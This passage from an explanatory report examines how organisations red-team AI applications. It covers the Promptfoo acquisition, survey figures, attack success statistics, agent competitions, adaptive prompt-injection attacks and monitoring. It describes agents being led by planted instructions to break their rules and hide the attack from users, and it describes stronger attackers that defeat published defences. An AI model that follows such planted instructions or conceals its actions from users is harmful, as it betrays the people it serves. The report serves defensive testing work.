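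This creates a conflict of interest, most clearly when an integrator uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's model and a competitor's. OpenAI would gain if the tool's attacks or scoring favoured its own model. It could also train its models to resist the tool's attacks, which would improve their scores without necessarily making them safer against other attacks. The public statements about the purchase contain no evidence that OpenAI has skewed the tool or trained its models in this way.

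The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* argues that developers across the industry adopted Promptfoo on the understanding that no single vendor owned it. According to Promptfoo's website, its users included teams at Anthropic and Google. Those teams now depend on a competitor to maintain a tool for finding weaknesses in their work.

To limit the problem, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting models from many providers. The licence lets anyone inspect the code, copy it and develop a separate version. This offers real protection against a crude bias, because outsiders could find it and publicise it. It protects less well against neglect, because copying the code is much easier than replacing the 248 people who have contributed to it, as the technology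 newsletter TinyFish points out.

Reading the open code also doesn't fully show how the tool grades answers. Promptfoo says some of its tests use an AI model to write attacks and grade the results, and TinyFish says the default grader runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. If so, one OpenAI model may be grading another, and the two could share blind spots. An integrator can check which grader it is using and choose a different one if the tool allows it.

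The purchase may also improve testing. OpenAI plans to make automated red teaming a standard part of Frontier, so customers who would never have installed a separate tool may test their agents for the first time. The founders also expect access to OpenAI's research to help them. A small integrator that would otherwise do no testing is probably better off with a convenient tool, even if the tool's owner has a conflict of interest.

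The conflict matters less if an integrator has already chosen its model and only wants to know whether an update made the application worse. Any constant bias would affect the results before and after the update alike. It matters more when the integrator compares suppliers or shows the results to an auditor. The integrator should then add a tool with a different owner and some of its own attacks. Switching to Garak or PyRIT would not remove the problem entirely, because their owners, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also sell AI. Agent Security Index lists two tools from outside the industry: Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, from the university ETH Zurich.

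### How many organisations test

Surveys give very different impressions of how common testing is, partly because they cover different things. The UK government paid for the DSIT and Home Office survey, which Ipsos carried out. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 804 people in 92 countries, according to AB magazine. Companies that sell security or testing published the others: SandboxAQ (reported in BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, 2025), Applause (in Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications*) and Kiteworks (in THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot*, 2026).

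| Source | Who paid for or published the survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Home Office | UK government | 2,112 businesses | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its cyber risks |
| World Economic Forum | World Economic Forum, with the consultancy Accenture | 804 people | 64% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment |
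| BetaNews | SandboxAQ | More than 100 security leaders | 28% had done a full security assessment specific to AI |
| Data Centre Solutions | Applause | More than 4,400 people | A third used rigorous testing such as red teaming |
| THE Journal | Kiteworks | 225 people in ten industries | 6% of education organisations had red teamed their AI |

The UK survey is the best guide to ordinary businesses because Ipsos questioned a representative sample and the government had no testing service to sell. Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had relevant practices, which is about 7% of all businesses. The share that had tested an AI application by attacking it is probably smaller, because a practice could be as simple as a rule about what staff may type into a chatbot. But some of the 31% were only considering AI and had nothing to test.

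The World Economic Forum found that the share of surveyed organisations that assess the security of AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Its respondents included senior executives and cybersecurity leaders, whose organisations are probably better prepared than most. An assessment could also consist only of reading a supplier's documents. The figures therefore reflect growing attention to AI security but don't measure how much red teaming takes place.

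The Kiteworks figure for education can't support a general claim about schools. If the 225 respondents were spread evenly over the ten industries, about 22 worked in education, and 6% of 22 is one or two people. Testing a system for children may still be more important than testing most others.

*Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t* reports HackerOne's survey of 303 security leaders in early 2026. Almost all were running more AI systems than a year earlier, but fewer said they formally tested most of those systems. In Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026*, half the respondents named a lack of internal expertise as a top obstacle to securing AI. Both companies sell security testing, so they benefit from such findings, although a skills shortage is plausible.

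Even if we knew exactly what share of organisations test their AI systems, we would not know how many should. For example, a company whose staff use a ready-made assistant to tidy up meeting notes may have reasonably decided not to red-team it.

### Arrangements for the retailer, the insurer and the bank

The retailer should use its own staff and its supplier's evidence. Two employees who handle returns could question the chatbot, and the retailer's usual IT provider could run the security test if the chat supplier has no results to share. If all the in-house work takes four person-days a year, it would fill only about 2% of a full-time tester's time.

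The insurer should hire an outside firm before launch and have its claims handlers help write the false claims. The firm should report to someone other than the manager of the claims assistant, such as the head of risk. After launch, trained security staff can run automated tests whenever the assistant changes. A bounty would be a poor fit for the insurer because it would invite strangers to submit fraudulent claims, although running it on a separate copy of the system would reduce that risk.

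Suppose the insurer spends 40 person-days on its first test and repeats part of the work four times in the year, at ten person-days each. The total of 80 person-days is a little over a third of one full-time job, so the insurer would need about eight such applications to occupy a team of three. If it has only one, using the outside firm and the part-time staff will cost less and make the testing more independent.

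The bank should have its fraud investigators work with data specialists who did not build the classifier. Tools such as Promptfoo are little help here because they work by sending prompts. An outside firm is worth hiring if it knows payment fraud or if the bank needs an independent opinion.

A dedicated team makes more sense if the classifier is one of many AI systems. The global bank in Casey's example had more than 50 uses for AI waiting for approval. At 100 hours each, testing 50 of them once would take about 625 working days, nearly a year's work for a team of three.

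## How much testing is enough and what the results show

Whoever tests the insurer's assistant will report an attack success rate, such as 3 successes in 300 attacks. The insurer then has to decide whether to launch the assistant, fix it or keep testing. The rate means little unless the insurer knows which attacks the testers tried, how they counted an attempt and how they recognised a success.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

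*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many let an automated judge decide what counted as harmful, which might be a list of refusal phrases, a safety filter or another language model.

To find out how much the choice of judge affects the measured success rate, the researchers gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which two small Llama models had produced under attack. One researcher also marked the answers by hand and found that the attack had succeeded in 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's. The automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

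All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that mattered most, the ones the researcher had marked as successes.

Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm. One model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged as violent and two others treated as parody. Other disagreements looked like errors, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The results also depended on the cutoff score. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5, and the success rate it measured was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

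The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that could be due to chance), while OpenAI's tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). Marking by hand showed little difference between the two models.

The models are old, and the researchers don't treat one person's ratings as the truth. All eight judges agreed when the difference was large, rating another attack method far more successful than this one. An automated judge can be good enough to detect a collapse in safety, but not to choose between two suppliers whose attack success rates are a point or two apart.

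Test results are easier to score when an application takes actions, because testers can check what it did. The insurer could count an attack as successful if the assistant pays more than it would have paid for the same document without the attack. Some uncertainty can still remain. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against agents, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

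Wan and colleagues recommend that testers check a sample by hand, state what they count as harmful, and report the judge's instructions, version and cutoff. The insurer can ask an outside firm for all of this before signing the contract.

### Two competitions against AI agents

Which attacks testers choose and how they count them can change the result even more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public competition to make AI agents break their rules. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings with tools and policies. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and didn't know which model they were attacking.

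Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every setting. Zou and colleagues reported an average rate of 12.7%, but they divided by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. A buyer comparing two test reports should therefore check which denominator each one uses.

Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The comparison is rough because one category of rule-breaking has no figure for indirect attacks, but it still supports the insurer testing first for instructions hidden in documents.

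*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which covered only indirect attacks. In most settings, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also hid it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

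The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the sharp differences between models as useful to anyone choosing one.

The 2026 results confirm that people can still defeat every model they seriously attack. It is harder to tell whether agents have become safer. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, close to 3.4% in 2025, but the models, settings and definition of success had all changed. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 of 37 settings, which no model had managed in 2025, but participants attacked it only about 12,000 times, compared with an average of about 82,000 times per model in the earlier competition.

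Dziemian and colleagues also collected 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, and ran them against all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%. The higher figures are closer to what an attacker with a good collection of attacks could achieve, because the lower ones include many failed attempts by people still learning.

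Neither set of rates predicts how often a real application will fail. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a dishonest claimant would have to guess much of this. But the participants had only one turn to attack, and a claimant can respond to a rejection.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the insurer's testers hide instructions in 300 claims and none of them works. The true success rate may still be above zero. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common convention is to find the *p* that would make such a run only 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

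When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. So 300 attempts without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. For the retailer's 50 off-task requests, the upper bound is about 6%.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, even against a product that detects 95% of attacks, as in Willison's example. If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

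The table combines the two calculations. It assumes that the true rate is as high as the clean result allows.

| Clean attempts in testing | Highest rate they allow | Chance of at least one success in 50 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

To be reasonably sure that an attacker with 50 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the insurer would need about 3,000 clean tests, or 60 for every try. It could get a similar result with far fewer tests by limiting each claimant to five automatic claims. If each try has a 1% chance of success, five tries give about a 5% chance, so 300 clean tests would be enough. The limit works only if the insurer can also stop a fraudster from opening ten policies to get more tries.

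### Why real attempts are not independent

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, but an attacker who finds an attack that works will use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If 0.5% of attacks on a model succeed, an attacker might therefore need 200 attempts on average for the first success but only about two more for the next.

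An attack discovered on one target can also work on others. A group of nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. For two models, successes rose sharply around the time participants discovered such reusable attacks.

The same problem can make a test look more thorough than it was. If testers reword one attack 300 times, they may have done little more than one test, and the upper bound of 1% doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. So the insurer should ask how many different approaches the testers tried, as well as how many attempts they made.

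An average can also overstate the danger. Nobody defeated Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the settings, so an attacker in one of these might fail however many times they tried. The insurer can't tell from an average across all the settings which kind its assistant resembles.

Attackers can also study the defence itself. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

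Models have since become much better at resisting familiar attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail less than 1% of the time against attacks carried over from the competition platform. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from a group of AI agents that share notes. It reliably made models follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust. Models resisted less as the researchers made the attacker more capable.

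These tests don't measure the risk of a finished product, because the researchers switched off the protections that surround Gemini and the planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. But a model that recognises only obviously malicious requests may not protect the insurer, because a payment of $500 instead of $200 looks ordinary.

The findings also make a clean automated scan less reassuring. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed sets of attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Most researchers who build stronger attackers don't release them, for fear of misuse. A scan with familiar attacks may therefore miss flaws that a determined attacker could exploit. Such scans remain useful for repeat tests and for weaker models.

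CSET concludes that red teaming can prove a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. Limits on permissions help because they work even if the estimated success rate is wrong. If conventional software stops automatic payments at $5,000 a day, manipulating the assistant can't cost the insurer more than that in a day.

### The case for monitoring

Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that testers didn't think of. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring deserves more attention than further improvements to the model. The paper reasons that all complex software has defects, and that the variation in a language model's output rules out the strong mathematical guarantees available for some conventional programs. Organisations should therefore expect successful attacks as part of normal operation and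 prepare to respond to them.

The researchers consider red teaming necessary but not sufficient. A test happens at one point in time and covers only the attacks its planners imagined, while attackers keep inventing new ones. The researchers also think that filters on individual inputs and outputs miss attacks that unfold over several steps.

They base their approach on how security teams monitor office computers for intrusions. They list 14 kinds of threat and suggest what to record for each. For a payment tool, the system might flag an amount far outside the usual range. To detect data leaking between customers, it might plant a unique made-up phrase in one customer's data and search for it in answers to others. It could also record how quickly staff reverse the agent's actions, since frequent quick reversals suggest a problem.

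Each of the insurer's records should link the uploaded document, the amount the assistant read from it, the decision and the payment. Reading only the assistant's explanations would not be enough, because thousands of successful attacks in the 2026 competition left no sign in the agent's reply.

Monitoring begins only once the system is live. Zhang and colleagues describe it as working "after deployment" and call the response to incidents "post hoc". By the time an alert appears, a fraudster may have withdrawn the money, and nobody can undo the leak of a medical record. The first customers would also be the ones to find the faults in a system that had never been tested.

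This reply is strongest for harm that nobody can undo and weaker when a monitor can act before the harm occurs, for example by holding an unusual payment until an employee has checked it. The insurer can also test its monitoring before launch. If testers get a false claim paid, they should check whether an alert appeared, who received it and how long that person took to respond.

Zhang and colleagues present an argument and a design but no experiment, so it isn't known how many attacks their system would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They acknowledge that legitimate instructions can look like malicious ones and that checking each step slows the application down. The logs can also expose customers' details to anyone who can read them.

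The amount of monitoring should depend on the damage an application can do. The retailer could read a sample of chats each week and check for wrong answers about refunds. The bank should compare its classifier's scores with the frauds that customers later report, because a well-disguised fraud won't trigger an alert.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examined injection attacks on five models and found average success rates ranging from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for a small Qwen model. An update from the same supplier will usually make a smaller difference, but a company that switches to a cheaper model could lose most of its protection without changing anything else.

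Some changes happen without the organisation deciding to make them. Zhang and colleagues imagine a legal assistant whose document collection refreshes overnight and fills with outdated cases because of a faulty data feed. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name. The organisation should record the version of every component, where the supplier reveals it, and run a few standard tests on a schedule to catch any changes it missed.

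| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or supplier | All stored attacks, a sample of new ones, and the legitimate requests |
| New system prompt | Off-task requests, rule-breaking requests and legitimate requests |
| New tool or permission | Attempts to misuse it, including in combination with data the application can already read |
| New source of documents | Indirect prompt injection, leaks and factual accuracy |
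| New group of users | Harmful content, language and misunderstandings typical of that group |
| New attack or incident elsewhere | The affected route only |

If the retailer starts selling to schools, for example, its chatbot may need tests for conversations with children even though the software is the same.

Software can rerun the stored attacks after every update. Nancy Wang of 1Password proposes that people then investigate only important differences from the previous results, according to Help Net Security. This is a sensible way to limit the work if someone also adds new attacks. Otherwise, the application may pass every time because its owner has fixed only the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

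A small difference between versions may be due to chance. Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks on each version, and none succeeds on the old one but two succeed on the new one. If the update had changed nothing, two successes placed at random among the 100 attempts would both fall on the new version about a quarter of the time. The insurer can't conclude that the update made the assistant worse, but it should still fix the weakness behind each success.

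### When to stop

It makes sense to stop a round of testing, even early, when further results are unlikely to change a decision. If 10 of the first 30 hidden instructions change a payment, the insurer already knows that it can't launch. Another 270 attempts would measure the problem more precisely, but the money would be better spent on a fix.

After a fix, the count of clean attempts restarts at zero because the earlier results came from a different system. Testers should repeat the successful attack, try variations on it and check that the fix hasn't made the assistant reject honest claims.

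The insurer should write its stopping rule before the test, when nobody is under pressure to launch. A reasonable rule would require testers to attack every high-ranked route in several ways, with time to adapt after each failure. They could stop once they had gone a fixed period, such as three working days, without finding a new kind of weakness. Every serious finding would need either a fix that passed a retest or a limit on the assistant's powers that made the weakness harmless. The three-day figure is a judgement, and a more dangerous application would need longer.

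The insurer can also estimate what more testing is worth. Going from 300 to 1,000 clean attempts lowers the upper bound on the attack success rate from 1% to 0.3%. If the insurer expects 1,000 hostile claims a year and could lose $500 on each success, the highest expected loss falls from $5,000 to $1,500. On these assumptions, the extra 700 attempts would not be worth more than $3,500 to an insurer that cared only about money. The calculation would be very different if a single success could expose every claimant's medical records.

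The retailer can stop testing once its chatbot has passed the 50-request check and answered every question about the returns policy correctly. The bank can end a round of testing but should schedule the next one.

### Whether testing reduces incidents

Attack success rates measure how often testers or competitors succeeded, not whether organisations that test have fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo told Help Net Security that nobody had compared incident rates across frameworks in a large, long-term study because the security of AI agents was too new a field. Even such a study would not isolate the effect of red teaming, which is only one part of a framework.

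Koyejo finds some encouragement in multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. He says specific controls like this reduced the risk of breaches in ways general policies couldn't. The analogy supports limiting an agent's permissions more than it supports testing, because a login control blocks an attack directly, while a test helps only if someone acts on the result.

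His laboratory has also found that choosing attacks automatically can cover more weaknesses than simpler methods while cutting computing costs by 42% to 58%. This is evidence that testing can become more efficient, but it doesn't measure how many incidents testing prevents.

Simply comparing companies could easily mislead. Those with the riskiest applications have the most reason to test, and those that monitor closely will notice more incidents, so testing could appear to cause the problems it was meant to prevent. A better study would compare similar applications, count incidents in the same way and record what each organisation had tested and fixed before launch.

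An organisation can collect some of this evidence from its own incidents. After each one, it can check whether its tests had covered the attacker's route. If they had, either the testers need stronger attacks or the fixes didn't work. If nobody had listed the route, the organisation needs to revise its threat model before paying for more tests based on the old one.
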